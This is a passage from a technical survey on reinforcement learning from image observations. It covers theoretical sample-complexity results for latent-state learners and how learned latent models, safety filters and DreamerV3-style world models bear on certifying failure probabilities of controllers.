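episodes to come within ε of the best average cost per step, where C depends on the system. For the arm, with 12 state numbers and six torques, the first factor is about 10^20. Doubling both dimensions multiplies it by 65,536, whereas doubling the dimension of a grid squares the number of cells. The size of the image doesn't appear.

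The theorem also assumes that the system is stable, meaning that it settles down when left alone. Mhammedi and colleagues write that this rarely holds in practice, and they name stability and Gaussian noise as the most important assumptions to remove. Decodability is harder to remove. They construct a one-dimensional, one-step problem with observation noise and only two candidate decoders, in which any algorithm needs on the order of 2^((1/ε)^(2/3)) episodes to find a decoder with error ε, or about 10^30 episodes for ε = 0.001.

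Because the linear equations hold in every state, a verifier could reuse the estimates of F and G for any controller, but not the decoders, which RichID trains for only one controller.

### Smooth motion

Most machines have nonlinear dynamics. *Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Latent Dynamics* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the RichCLD framework, which allows any motion that meets a smoothness condition. If two state-action pairs are a distance D apart, the probability of any event at the next step may differ between them by at most D, and so may the reward.

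Random noise makes this assumption easier to satisfy. If the next state has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, shifting its mean by 0.1 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.04. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the same shift can change the probability of an event by almost 1, because the two distributions barely overlap. Without noise, the assumption fails wherever two nearby states lead to different successors. It therefore excludes deterministic transitions, the easiest case for PCID, unless the next state never varies.

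Song and colleagues first prove that learning is possible, using a variant of GOLF, the optimistic method behind m-GOLF. With d = d_s + d_a, and with a total reward of at most 1 per episode, the number of episodes is of order

H^(2d + d_a + 3)·log|Φ| / ε^(2d + d_a + 2),

apart from other logarithmic factors. The exponents come from dividing the space into cells. Treating a cell of width η as a single state costs up to about η per step, so η has to shrink in proportion to ε/H, and the number of cells grows as (H/ε)^d. For a point that moves in a plane, d_s = d_a = 2 and the bound grows as 1/ε^12. For the arm it grows as 1/ε^44. If the agent sees the state directly, the best possible exponents are 6 and 20. Song and colleagues don't know whether the gap is necessary. Part of it comes from the square of the number of cells, which also appears in existing analyses of block MDPs.

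A weaker assumption requires only that the best achievable future reward changes smoothly with the state and action. This is enough when the agent sees the state. For agents that see images instead, Song and colleagues construct problems with two actions and on the order of H cells in which any algorithm needs about min(|Φ|, √|X|, 2^{cH}) episodes, where |X| is the number of observations and c > 0 is a constant. They leave open the case where nearby states must lead to nearby successors, an intermediate assumption that a machine with little or no noise could satisfy.

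### Adapting BRIEE's test

The objectives of HOMER and MusIK don't extend directly to continuous hidden states. HOMER's best classifier depends on how likely the next state s′ is, and the smoothness assumption doesn't limit how that likelihood varies with s′. The likelihood can therefore jump, which makes the class of possible classifiers too rich to search with few samples. Song and colleagues prove that the best predictors for both HOMER and MusIK may not be smooth.

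BRIEE's objective adapts more easily because, under the smoothness assumption, the average of any bounded function f(x′) changes gradually with the true state. Song and colleagues therefore replace BRIEE's prediction tables with smooth functions of the decoder's output, and call the method BCRL.C. Its mean squared error shrinks as N^(−1/(d+1)) with N samples and a d-dimensional state. For motion in a plane, where the state has four dimensions (two for position and two for velocity), reducing the error tenfold takes 100,000 times as much data.

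The full algorithm, CRIEE, follows BRIEE's loop. It divides the learned latent space into cells and gives a bonus to cells the agent has rarely visited. The exponents in its bound are of order d², which is worse than GOLF's, but one can attempt its main computation with gradient methods.

The experiments tested BCRL.C without CRIEE's exploration. In three mazes, a point moved through a unit square, and each observation was a 100 × 100 image with one lit pixel. BCRL.C learned from 500,000 random steps, with a restart at a random position every 2,000 steps. Song and colleagues then grouped the learned representations into 16 clusters. The clusters didn't group points across walls, except when the prediction functions didn't have to be smooth.

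In two simulated locomotion tasks, a walker and a cheetah, agents trained on recorded data did about as well with BCRL.C's representation as with that of PCLaSt, the best earlier method on this benchmark, and much better than with a random network. These results support the smoothness constraint as a way to train a decoder, but they don't show that CRIEE can explore.

The maze's transitions also change sharply over short distances. The random displacement is at most 0.01 in each direction, so two points 0.01 apart can have no possible next positions in common. To satisfy the smoothness assumption, we have to multiply distances by 100, which gives the square 10,000 times as many cells of a given width.

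### When a problem stays learnable behind images

RichID and CRIEE each showed that a class of problems that is learnable when the agent sees the state stays learnable when it sees images instead. In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) ask whether this is true of every such class. They call a class of latent problems statistically modular if, for every decoder class Φ, the number of episodes needed with images is polynomial in log|Φ| and the number needed when the agent sees the state.

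The answer is no for most of the classes they examine. Their counterexample has N binary trees with N leaves each. An episode starts at the root of a random tree, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the leaf whose number matches the tree's. An agent that sees the state and knows the rules needs no training episodes. When the agent sees observations instead, an unknown shift changes the tree's number, so tree 7 may appear as tree 12. There are N possible shifts, so the decoder class Φ has N members. The trees are identical apart from the reward, so the agent learns nothing about the shift by moving around in them and can test roughly one guess per episode. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of N/log N episodes. For N = 1,000,000, log|Φ| is about 14, but N/log N is about 72,000.

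The example is consistent with the block MDP theorems because it has about N² leaf states and the theorems' bounds are polynomial in S. It rules out methods that try to avoid dependence on S by using structure in the rewards or value functions. Amortila and colleagues show that problems with low Bellman rank, the property behind OLIVE's guarantee, are not modular in general, but problems with few states or with known deterministic transitions are.

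Their main positive condition is a bound on the pushforward coverability coefficient:

C_push = max_h min_μ max_{s,a,s′} T(s′ | s, a)/μ(s′),

where μ is a distribution over the states at step h. It is the ratio that Li's thesis uses for resets, but with the best possible μ, so it is again at most S when there are S states. In the trees, every leaf is the certain result of some move, so μ has to cover N² leaves equally and C_push is N². If C_push is small, a polynomial number of episodes is enough, given a class that contains the true latent model as well as Φ. The bound also contains a log log S term, which Amortila and colleagues suspect is unnecessary.

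They prove the result for countable state spaces and expect it to extend to continuous ones. In the maze, away from the walls, the next position is spread evenly over a square of side 0.01, so C_push would be about 10,000. For an arm whose state consists of 12 numbers, C_push would be 10^24 if the noise covered one per cent of each number's range, and could be infinite if there were no noise.

### Plugging in a latent-state learner

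Amortila and colleagues give a general recipe for learning in a modular class, O2L (observable-to-latent), which can use any learner designed for visible states. In each of T rounds, O2L picks a decoder, starts a fresh copy of the learner, and runs it for K episodes on the decoded states as if they were real. At the end it returns a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. Amortila and colleagues analyse two ways to choose the decoder.

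In the first case, a simulator reveals the latent states after each episode. The expected number of decoding mistakes over all rounds is then at most of order H·log|Φ|, so the average per round becomes negligible after enough rounds. If the learner's error shrinks as 1/√K, O2L comes within ε of the best policy in about H·log|Φ|/ε⁵ episodes, omitting the learner's dependence on the latent problem. This works for every class of latent problems, including the trees, where one revealed state is enough to identify the shift.

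The second way is self-predictive estimation, which needs no revealed states. It fits a decoder φ and a latent model together, so that the model uses φ(x) and the action to predict the reward and the next decoded state φ(x′), but not the image itself. Many large neural world models train on a similar objective, but without this guarantee. The danger is that the decoder can map every observation to the same state, which makes the next state perfectly predictable. In a combination lock, no data rule out such a decoder until the agent finds the reward. Amortila and colleagues therefore favour latent models that predict a high reward, as OLIVE favours optimistic value functions.

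Their proof also needs a class that can describe how the labels of a wrong decoder evolve. In a block MDP one can always build such a class, and the logarithm of its size is of order HS². The resulting bound grows as 1/ε^14, and they don't know whether the optimistic search can be implemented efficiently. The theorem bounds how much reward the policy loses but doesn't certify the fitted model. The optimism is also a problem for a verifier, since a model that predicts high rewards may underestimate failures.

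### Cells for a finite-state verifier

To use a finite-state verifier, we would have to divide the latent space into cells. Under the RichCLD assumption, the probability of any next-step event differs by at most η between two states in a cell of width η. Each range in an interval MDP would have to allow for this variation as well as the statistical error. Over 20 steps, the variation alone can add up to 20η, so keeping it to at most 10⁻⁴ requires η ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁶. The framework's covering bound of (2/η)^{d_s} then gives up to 1.6 × 10^11 cells for two dimensions and about 10^67 for the arm. For the maze, with distances multiplied by 100, it gives about 10^15.

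Cells that touch the failure region have to count as failures, so those on its edge add some false alarms. Finer cells near the edge and coarser ones elsewhere would reduce the total number of false alarms, if the dynamics allow it.

A decoder can be exactly right in a block MDP, but one that outputs real numbers is always slightly off, and near a boundary a small error puts an observation in the wrong cell. If the decoder's mean squared error is 10⁻⁶, at most one observation in 10,000 is off by more than 0.1, so each cell would need a margin of 0.1, which is 20,000 times the width calculated above. BCRL.C's theorem bounds errors in predicting averages, not the decoder's error, so a small cell in the learned space may contain true states that are far apart.

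Sampled states could replace the grid. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that any environment with a finite C_push has a finite model that reproduces the value of every policy in a given class to within ε. The model has about C_push/ε² states per step, up to logarithmic factors. Estimating failure probabilities in the maze to within 10⁻⁴ would take about 10¹² states per step, a thousandth of the number of grid cells. But the theorem only shows that such a model exists. The construction draws its states from the distribution μ and uses the ratio of the transition probabilities to μ, and a learner that sees only images knows neither.

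## From a learned latent model to a verified bound on failure

The theorems for PCID, HOMER and MusIK concern reaching states and earning reward, and none bounds a probability of failure. PCID's theorem comes closest because it covers a complete latent model, bounding the decoder's error rate in each state by ε_f and the total transition error for each state and action by ε_p. The derivation below uses ε_f and ε_p to bound the probability of failure. It is an inference from lemmas by Du and colleagues, not a published theorem.

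### Failure as a reward

Suppose someone has marked the unsafe latent states. We can change the environment so that an agent that enters one of them stays in a "failed" state until the episode ends. If the only reward is 1 for ending the episode in the failed state, a controller's expected reward equals its failure probability. Let F be the highest failure probability of any controller in the real environment, and let F̂ be the highest in the learned model. We want to show that F can't be much larger than F̂.

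1. **From images to latent states.** As noted earlier, a controller that reacts to the raw image behaves, at the level of latent states, like one that picks its actions at random. This remains true if it remembers earlier images, except that the odds may then depend on the latent states and actions so far. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so no such policy fails more often than the most dangerous fixed rule, which assigns one action to each state at each level. F is the failure probability of that rule.
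2. **From the real transitions to the estimated ones.** Take any fixed rule and run it in both models. Du and colleagues prove that the two distributions over states at level h differ by at most hε_p, adding up absolute differences. Each step adds at most ε_p, and earlier differences don't grow because transition probabilities sum to 1. The failed state adds no error, since both models treat it identically. After H steps the total difference is at most Hε_p, and the probability of any one event differs by at most half of that.
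3. **From one rule to all of them.** The bound holds for every rule, so it also holds for the most dangerous one.

Every controller's failure probability is therefore at most

F̂ + Hε_p/2.

The planning error in Du and colleagues' result is of order H(ε_f + ε_p). It includes the decoding error ε_f because their planned policy has to act through the decoder. The bound on failure does not include ε_f, because a verifier only has to account for what the worst rule could do and can compute F̂ without running anything.

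Decoding errors still matter indirectly, because PCID counts transitions between decoded labels. By the estimate in the proof, these errors can bias the transition probabilities out of a state by up to 4S²ε_f/η_min in total. With 10 states per level and η_min = 0.1, keeping the bias below 10⁻⁵ requires a decoder that errs on at most one in 400 million images.

The planning error gives a lower bound that can be used as a check. When the rule most likely to fail in the model is run through the decoder in the real environment, it fails with probability at least F − 2H(ε_f + ε_p). If it fails far less often than F̂, the bound is loose or one of the assumptions is wrong.

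### What the bound costs

Take 10 states per level, 4 actions, 100 levels and η_min = 0.1, and suppose the learned model may add at most about 0.001 to the failure probability. The transition errors then have to be of order 0.001/100 = 10⁻⁵. Estimating a distribution over S states to accuracy ε_p takes on the order of S/ε_p² samples, and PCID's exploration may produce a given state–action pair only once in about SA/η_min episodes. With ε_p = ε/H, the product is

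S²AH²/(η_min·ε²) = 4 × 10¹³ episodes,

leaving out constants and logarithms. This is the cost for one level. For all 100 levels, at a thousand episodes per second, it comes to about 127,000 years.

The bound for the regression that finds the states is even larger, at about 2.6 × 10¹⁴·log|G|/γ² episodes per level, where G is PCID's function class and γ is the separation between backward vectors. PCID's theorem also holds only for very small ε, here at most about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ for γ = 1. An accuracy of 0.001 is outside this range, so the figure of 4 × 10¹³ episodes for estimating the transition table applies only if an accurate enough decoder is already available. At the largest ε that the theorem allows, estimating the table takes about 10²⁹ episodes.

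The number of episodes is this high partly because the analysis requires the same accuracy in every state. A rarely reached state gets fewer samples, but its errors also affect fewer episodes. If the error in each row of the table is weighted by how often a controller can visit that row, a factor of S replaces 1/η_min, and the transition step needs on the order of S³AH²/ε² episodes per level. With the numbers above, this is again 4 × 10¹³. If η_min were one in a million, the original formula would give 4 × 10¹⁸, while the refined one would still give 4 × 10¹³. This refinement is also an inference, and it doesn't reduce the number of episodes the regression needs.

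Testing a single controller directly takes far less work. If it completes 3,000 independent episodes without a failure, its failure probability is below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, and no latent model is needed. A latent model is worth learning only when the claim has to cover many controllers. This example has 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², fixed rules.

### Restricting the controllers

A bound that covers every controller is often uninformative, because some controllers steer the system into failure. In the combination lock, a single wrong action leads to the dead state. If the dead state counts as failure, F is 1 regardless of how much data is collected.

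A safety filter excludes such controllers. It decodes each image, looks up which actions are allowed in that state, and replaces any disallowed action the controller proposes. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, point out that existing methods for this, known as shielding, need an abstract model of the environment's safety aspects in advance. A learned latent model could be used instead.

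The filter brings the decoding error back. As with any policy that acts on decoded labels, the chance that an error makes it behave differently from an ideal filter, one that knows the latent state, is at most Hε_f per episode. The failure probability of every controller behind the filter is therefore at most

F̂_filter + Hε_p/2 + Hε_f,

where F̂_filter is the highest failure probability in the learned model when only allowed actions are available. Splitting an error budget of 0.001 equally over 100 steps leaves ε_p = 10⁻⁵ and ε_f = 5 × 10⁻⁶.

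### When the images change

The emission distributions q(· | s) shift when a camera ages, the seasons change, or a robot moves to a building with different lighting. These shifts affect the two bounds differently.

The bound for all controllers doesn't depend on q, because F is a property of the transitions. It still holds under new lighting, and even in fog that makes different states look alike, since a controller with less information can't fail more often than the most dangerous rule with full information. The filter bound does depend on q. If the probability of any set of images in some state changes by at most ν, the decoder's error rate in that state can rise to ε_f + ν. Over 100 steps, this can add as much as 100ν to the bound. A change that affects one image in 100,000 uses up the whole budget of 0.001, and one that affects one image in 100 makes the bound useless.

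If a disturbance lasts for whole episodes, we can count the affected episodes instead of the affected images. For example, if 1 per cent of episodes are foggy, fog adds at most 0.01 to the bound on the failure probability, however badly the decoder does in fog.

A change in the transitions, such as one caused by a wet floor, weakens both bounds. If the transition probabilities out of each state and action change by at most κ in total, the failure probability can rise by up to Hκ/2. Training data can't bound ν or κ, because both depend on where the system will run.

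PCID's regression offers a partial alarm. Under the theorem, it maps all but a fraction ε_f of the images from a state very close to that state's backward vector, so the robot could stop whenever an image lands far from every cluster. This would rarely cause a false alarm on familiar images. But the regression can also map an unfamiliar image into the middle of the wrong cluster, and the theorem doesn't limit how often this happens.

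### Auto-encoded MDPs

Delgrange and colleagues instead start with a policy already trained by ordinary deep reinforcement learning and build a finite model of how the environment behaves under it. Their 2021 method does this with a variational autoencoder, and *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) uses a different training objective. In both, an encoder φ maps each state to a string of bits, a latent model gives the transition probabilities between strings, and a simplified copy of the policy, the distilled policy, chooses actions based on the string alone. Both methods verify and deploy the distilled policy, not the original.

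The objective in the 2023 paper has four parts:

- The reconstruction loss measures how well a decoder network recovers the original states and actions from the bits.
- The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the latent model's.
- The transition loss L_P is the average distance between two distributions over the next string: the one that results from running the environment and encoding the outcome, and the one that the latent model predicts.
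- The steady-state term compares the transitions that the original policy produces with those that the latent model generates when it runs on its own under the distilled policy. This trains the copy.

The distances are Wasserstein distances, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. To estimate them, two auxiliary networks are trained to find functions whose averages differ under the two distributions, much as BRIEE searches for functions that its decoder predicts badly.

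Delgrange and colleagues use a small chain to illustrate a problem with representing states as bits. From the start, the agent moves to a goal state with probability ½ and to each of two unsafe states with probability ¼. One bit marks the goal, one marks unsafe states and a third distinguishes the two unsafe states. A model that draws the bits independently matches each bit's average, but it gives probability ¼ to states marked both goal and unsafe and 3/16 to staying at the start, neither of which can happen. The 2023 method therefore generates the bits in order, each conditional on the earlier ones.

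The formal guarantee is a bisimulation bound. Let d(s, φ(s)) be the largest difference between the real environment, started in s, and the latent model, started in φ(s), over a family of discounted properties that includes reaching an unsafe state. Discounting multiplies an event at step t by γᵗ, where γ < 1 is now the discount factor instead of PCID's separation. Then

average of d(s, φ(s)) ≤ (L_R + γL_P)/(1 − γ),

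where the average runs over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. The formula adds up one step's error over all future steps, and for γ = 0.99 it multiplies L_P by 99.

The theorem assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning the process keeps revisiting the same states under any policy. Episodic tasks satisfy this because they reset. The encoder must also preserve labels such as "unsafe". The method guarantees this by copying the labels into reserved bits, so it needs a reliable signal of whether the current state is unsafe.

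Delgrange and colleagues tested the 2023 method on five standard control tasks, training each model for 120,000 to 430,000 steps. States were two to eight numbers, not images. For each task they report the latent model's discounted probability of failure and high-probability upper bounds on the two losses. Failure means an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and LunarLander, missing the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, and not reaching and staying in a safe region in Pendulum. The last column below applies the bisimulation bound to the reported losses and isn't in the paper.

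| Task | Latent states | L_R | L_P | Discounted failure | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 0 | 39 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 68 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 15 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 56 |

The error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so bounds between 15 and 68 certify nothing about failure. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 would require an L_P of about 10⁻⁵, 13,000 times smaller than the best value in the table. PCID's bound requires equally accurate transitions, because errors accumulate over 100 steps nearly as they do with a discount of 0.99.

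The failure values may still be good estimates. The distilled policies recovered the original policies' performance, and sometimes exceeded it, when Delgrange and colleagues ran them in the real environment. But two features of the guarantee make the values hard to interpret:

- A failure at step 200 counts for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. A controller that failed at that step in 24 per cent of episodes would have a discounted failure probability of 0.032, the same as CartPole's.
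- The bound is an average over visited states, while a safety claim concerns the start of an episode. If episodes last 200 steps, the start accounts for about one visit in 200, so the error there can be 200 times the average.

A second bound in the paper compares two states that share a string. It contains the factor 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is how often the distilled policy visits state s. A good policy rarely comes near failure, so the bound is weakest for states just before a failure.

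One advantage of this approach over the block MDP theorems is that it doesn't assume the environment has a few hidden states or that a function class contains the true decoder. If the encoder merges states that behave differently, and the policy visits them often, L_P is large and measurable from data. PCID guarantees ε_f and ε_p if its assumptions hold, but never measures them.

### Measuring the errors on a policy cover

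The two approaches can be combined, at least on paper. Take any decoder and any latent model, however they came about, as long as the decoder gives every unsafe observation an unsafe label. For an observation x and action a, let ℓ(x, a) be the largest error that the model makes in the probability of any set of next labels. Then for every controller,

failure probability ≤ F̂ + the sum over steps of the average of ℓ(x, a) under that controller.

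To see why, consider the model's worst-case probability of failure from each label. In a real episode, this probability starts at F̂ and ends at 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. Because it is computed for the most dangerous actions, its expected value can increase in any step only through the model's errors, and by at most ℓ(x, a). This argument is an inference, and it doesn't assume realizability or a correct decoder.

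The average still depends on the controller, but in a block MDP a policy cover removes this dependence. If the cover reaches every state at least half as often as any controller can, and the agent then acts at random, no controller produces any observation and action more than 2SA times as often as the cover does. If the loss measured on the cover's data is L at each level, the error for every controller is therefore at most 2SAH·L. With the earlier numbers, an error of 0.001 requires L to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The guarantee still depends on the cover having found every reachable state, which no finite amount of data can fully establish.

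Measuring ℓ is the difficult part, because each image occurs only once and the data therefore contain only one sample from its next-state distribution. One safe estimate is the probability the model gives to all labels other than the one that came next. On average this is never below the true error, but it can be far above it. For a transition that goes one way 90 per cent of the time and another way 10 per cent, it averages 0.18 even if the model is perfect. Networks like those that Delgrange and colleagues train give a finer measurement, but a network's failure to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. A simulator that can return to the same observation and repeat the action would solve the problem.

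### Cameras and confusion matrices

Engineers who verify camera-based systems usually know the relevant states from the start. A standard test case is TaxiNet, a neural network that uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. Distance and heading don't have to be discovered, and the uncertainty is in the network.

One approach replaces the camera and the network with a confusion matrix, a table C(ŝ | s) of how often the network reports ŝ when the true state is s. The engineers estimate it from images whose true position they know. If a control rule k chooses the steering from the estimate, the aircraft moves from s to s′ with probability

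Σ C(ŝ | s)·T(s′ | s, k(ŝ)),

where the sum runs over all estimates ŝ. Standard software can then compute the probability of leaving the pavement. The same matrix serves every rule that steers by the network's estimate, but not a controller that uses the image in some other way. If engineers retrain the network, they need a new matrix.

Multiplying these probabilities over several steps assumes that the network's errors are independent from one frame to the next, given the states. Suppose the network is wrong on 10 per cent of images and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after three wrong estimates in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that the network is wrong on any three given frames is 0.001. If the errors all come from low sun, which lasts for the whole run in one run out of ten, the probability is 0.1. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases. The same assumption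 holds in block MDPs, where each observation is drawn afresh from the current state. The filter bound relies on a weaker assumption, that the error rate stays below ε_f whatever happened earlier in the episode.

The paired trajectories in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* do record errors in the order in which they occurred.

The certificates differ mainly in how many controllers they cover and in what someone has actually tested:

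| Certificate | Controllers covered | Type of bound | Latent states | Tested on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCID's model, no filter | all | worst case | assumed to exist, then learned | nothing |
| PCID's model with a filter | all behind the filter | worst case | assumed to exist, then learned | nothing |
| Auto-encoded MDP | the distilled policy | average over its visits | learned, need not be exact | reward and transition losses |
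| Loss measured on a cover | all | worst case | assumed for the factor 2SA | transition loss |
| Confusion matrix | all that act on the estimate | average over test images | chosen by engineers | perception errors |

### Unsafe events finer than a latent state

The latent states may not record a collision, as in the earlier narrow-corridor example, but in an exact block MDP the bound extends to such events. If a state's images show contact with a fixed probability u(s), the verifier sends the agent to the failed state with probability u(s) on each visit. An error of ε_u in these probabilities adds at most Hε_u to the bound. To keep this addition within 0.001 over 100 steps, ε_u must be at most 10⁻⁵. Confirming that a state's contact probability is that low takes about 300,000 labelled images of the state, none showing contact.

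This stops working when the irrelevant part of the image persists over time. Suppose a robot crosses a road once per episode, and at each step it has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a truck about to pass. A decoder that keeps only what the robot controls discards the truck. If the data come from crossings at random moments, the model gives each crossing a 1 per cent chance of collision, so F̂ is 0.01. A controller that waits at the kerb until it sees a truck and then steps out will collide within 100 steps 63 per cent of the time, which is 63 times the supposed worst case.

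The argument for all controllers fails here because u is no longer a fixed property of the state. A careful controller, which crosses only when the road is clear, does better than the model can represent. A verifier who wants either result must include the truck in the latent state, although algorithms such as AC-State succeed by leaving it out.

Some events happen between observations. If a camera records ten frames per second and a contact lasts a fiftieth of a second, most contacts will appear in no image. The probability of contact must then be assigned to transitions instead of states, and estimating it requires a separate sensor, such as a force sensor.

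### Assumptions that data can refute but not prove

If PCID's function class only approximately satisfies realizability, the error rate ε_f has a floor that more data can't lower. For a filter with a budget of 0.001 over 100 steps, a floor of one decoding error per 10,000 images is 20 times too high. Steier notes that guarantees for learning from recorded data assume exact realizability, and that theorists lack a sharp account of how approximation, estimation and coverage errors combine when that assumption fails.

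Steier also proposes a practical test for linear value functions. The user collects data with random actions, fits value functions by regression, and checks on fresh data whether the Bellman errors grow with the horizon. Growth shows that the class of value functions is too poor. But passing the test gives little evidence about states that random actions don't reach. At level 30 of the stochastic lock, nearly every random episode is in the dead state, where the future reward is always zero and even a very poor class fits perfectly.

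A verifier can replace the assumption that the class contains a perfect decoder with a weaker one that data can support. The filter bound only requires one particular decoder to be wrong at most five times in a million in every state. If the states are recorded, an ordinary statistical test can check this. Establishing it with 95 per cent confidence for all 1,000 combinations of state and level at once takes about 2 million error-free images of each combination, or 2 billion in total. Only a simulator could supply that many labels. The certificate then holds for the simulator's images, and extending it to a real camera reintroduces the difference ν between the two image distributions, which no test inside the simulator can measure.

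## Deep latent world models compared with the provable algorithms

Engineers who train agents on images rarely use the algorithms described so far. They more often use a deep world model, a neural network that compresses each observation into a code and predicts which code and reward will follow each action. The agent can then practise on these predictions instead of in the environment. The usual example is DreamerV3, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats as representative.

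### How DreamerV3 learns its codes

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, train a world model together with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The world model has a memory h_t, a vector of numbers that it updates at every step:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

An encoder then draws a code z_t from a distribution q(z_t | h_t, x_t), which depends on the memory h_t and the current image x_t. The code is a list of variables that each take one of a fixed number of values. Other networks use the memory and the code to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues. A dynamics predictor p(z_t | h_t) predicts the code from the memory alone, and training brings the two distributions over codes closer together.

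The gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly p predicts codes drawn from q. The loss for one step is

prediction error + max(1, KL with q held fixed) + 0.1·max(1, KL with p held fixed).

The second term trains only the predictor. The third, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. An encoder that gave every image the same code would make both terms zero, so Hafner and colleagues switch them off once the gap falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). The actor learns entirely from 16-step sequences that the world model generates.

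| Part | DreamerV3 | Provable algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| What the code helps to predict | image, reward, end of episode, next code | previous state and action (PCID), real or shuffled transition (HOMER), action and route (MusIK) |
| Exploration | small bonus for random actions | a policy for each discovered state, or a bonus for rare labels (BRIEE) |
| Latent space | many code variables plus a continuous memory | a number of labels that the user sets |
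| What an observation must reveal | no fixed requirement | its latent state |
| What the theorem covers | no theorem | a policy cover or a near-optimal policy, and for PCID a latent model |

The latent spaces differ greatly in size. An earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports that DreamerV3's default model has 64 values for each code variable and 8,192 numbers in its memory. Ten such variables have about 10^18 combinations, and with that many labels the first term of HOMER's bound would exceed 10^144. DreamerV3 relies on its networks to generalise from one code to similar ones instead of counting visits to codes, and no theorem bounds how well they generalise.

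DreamerV3 also assumes less about the images. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains, its encoder uses the memory as well as the current image, so it can estimate the state when one image is ambiguous. The theorems for short histories cover this case, but their bounds grow exponentially with the length of the history.

To keep the KL terms stable, Hafner and colleagues mix 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into the encoder and the dynamics predictor, which would be a problem for a verifier. With 64 values per variable, no value can then have a probability below about 0.00016. If one value of one variable marked a failure, the model would predict a failure in at least 1.5 per cent of 100-step episodes, even if the real system never failed. It could not support a claim that the failure rate is one in ten thousand episodes without some change to the predictor.

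### Exploration when rewards are rare

In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues start the reward predictor and the critic at zero to avoid imaginary rewards early in training. Until the agent finds a real reward, the actor is trained only on the bonus for randomness, so it keeps acting at random. This suggests that DreamerV3 would fail on a long combination lock that gives no reward before the end, though that is an inference from the loss and not a published result. The provable algorithms succeed there because they treat reaching each new state as a goal in itself.

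Minecraft, the hardest task in the paper, contained a lock of this kind. Breaking a block requires holding one button for up to 400 steps. With 25 actions, a random policy has a probability of about 10^−560 of holding it for 400 steps, compared with 10^−100 for opening the diabolical lock. Following earlier work, Hafner and colleagues changed the game so that blocks break within a few steps. They argue that holding a button isn't what makes Minecraft interesting, and that an agent could overcome the problem by learning to repeat actions.

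In the modified game, the agent has to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. It earns a reward of 1 for each of 12 items on the way, such as a log, a stone pickaxe and the diamond itself. All ten DreamerV3 runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human data, and none of the competing algorithms found any. At the end of training, the agent obtained a diamond in 0.4 per cent of episodes. The intermediate rewards matter a great deal because they guide the agent towards the diamond, whereas a combination lock gives no such guidance.

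The preprint's scores on two Atari games with rare rewards are much weaker. DreamerV3 scored 1,852 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with a human reference score of 4,753, and 0 on Pitfall, compared with a human reference score of 6,464.

The provable algorithms are not a ready replacement for deep latent world models. A Minecraft episode can last 36,000 steps, 360 times as long as an episode of the largest lock. One term in HOMER's bound grows with the fourth power of the episode length, so the longer episode makes that term about 1.7 × 10^10 times as large.

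### When the best reconstruction ignores the state

Theorists have more reason to doubt reconstruction than any other part of DreamerV3. Misra and colleagues construct an environment with two states whose observations are strings of bits. The first bit marks the state, and the others are coin flips. An autoencoder has to compress each string into a single bit and reconstruct the string from it.

Suppose there are ten bits, one for the state and nine coin flips, and the first state occurs 70 per cent of the time. If the code stores the state, the decoder has to guess all nine coin flips and gets 4.5 wrong on average. If the code stores a coin flip instead, the decoder gets four of the other eight wrong on average, plus 0.3 errors from always guessing the more common state, for a total of 4.3. The code with the lowest reconstruction error therefore stores noise and ignores the state. If the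 states are equally common, both codes have the same error, so the loss doesn't favour storing the state.

DreamerV3's latent state can hold far more than one bit, so it can store the state and the noise together. This solves the problem for an actor network, which can learn to ignore the noise. It doesn't solve it for an algorithm that counts visits to each code, because each stored coin flip doubles the number of codes.

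The loss also affects which details the code is at risk of omitting. Suppose a window covers 100 pixels and is lit at random in half the frames. If the code omits it, the decoder's best prediction for each pixel is one half, and the loss (half the squared error) rises by 12.5. Storing it adds one unpredictable bit, or 0.69 nats, which raises the loss by 0.07 after applying the weight of 0.1. Training therefore strongly favours storing the window.

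Suppose a warning light covers one pixel and comes on unpredictably in one frame in 10,000. Omitting it raises the average loss by about 0.00005, while storing it adds about 0.0001 if other details have already used up the free allowance of 1 nat, so training favours leaving it out. But if the light always marks the end of an episode, storing it also lowers the loss for predicting the ending by about 0.001, and training favours keeping it. This calculation is also an inference, and real networks don't follow such small differences exactly. It suggests that a model is most likely to store a rare, inconspicuous failure state when a reward or an ending marks it.

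In practice, DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on reconstruction. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by blocking either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the codes. Misra and colleagues' example is a worst case, and these tasks evidently don't resemble it.

### Predicting codes instead of images

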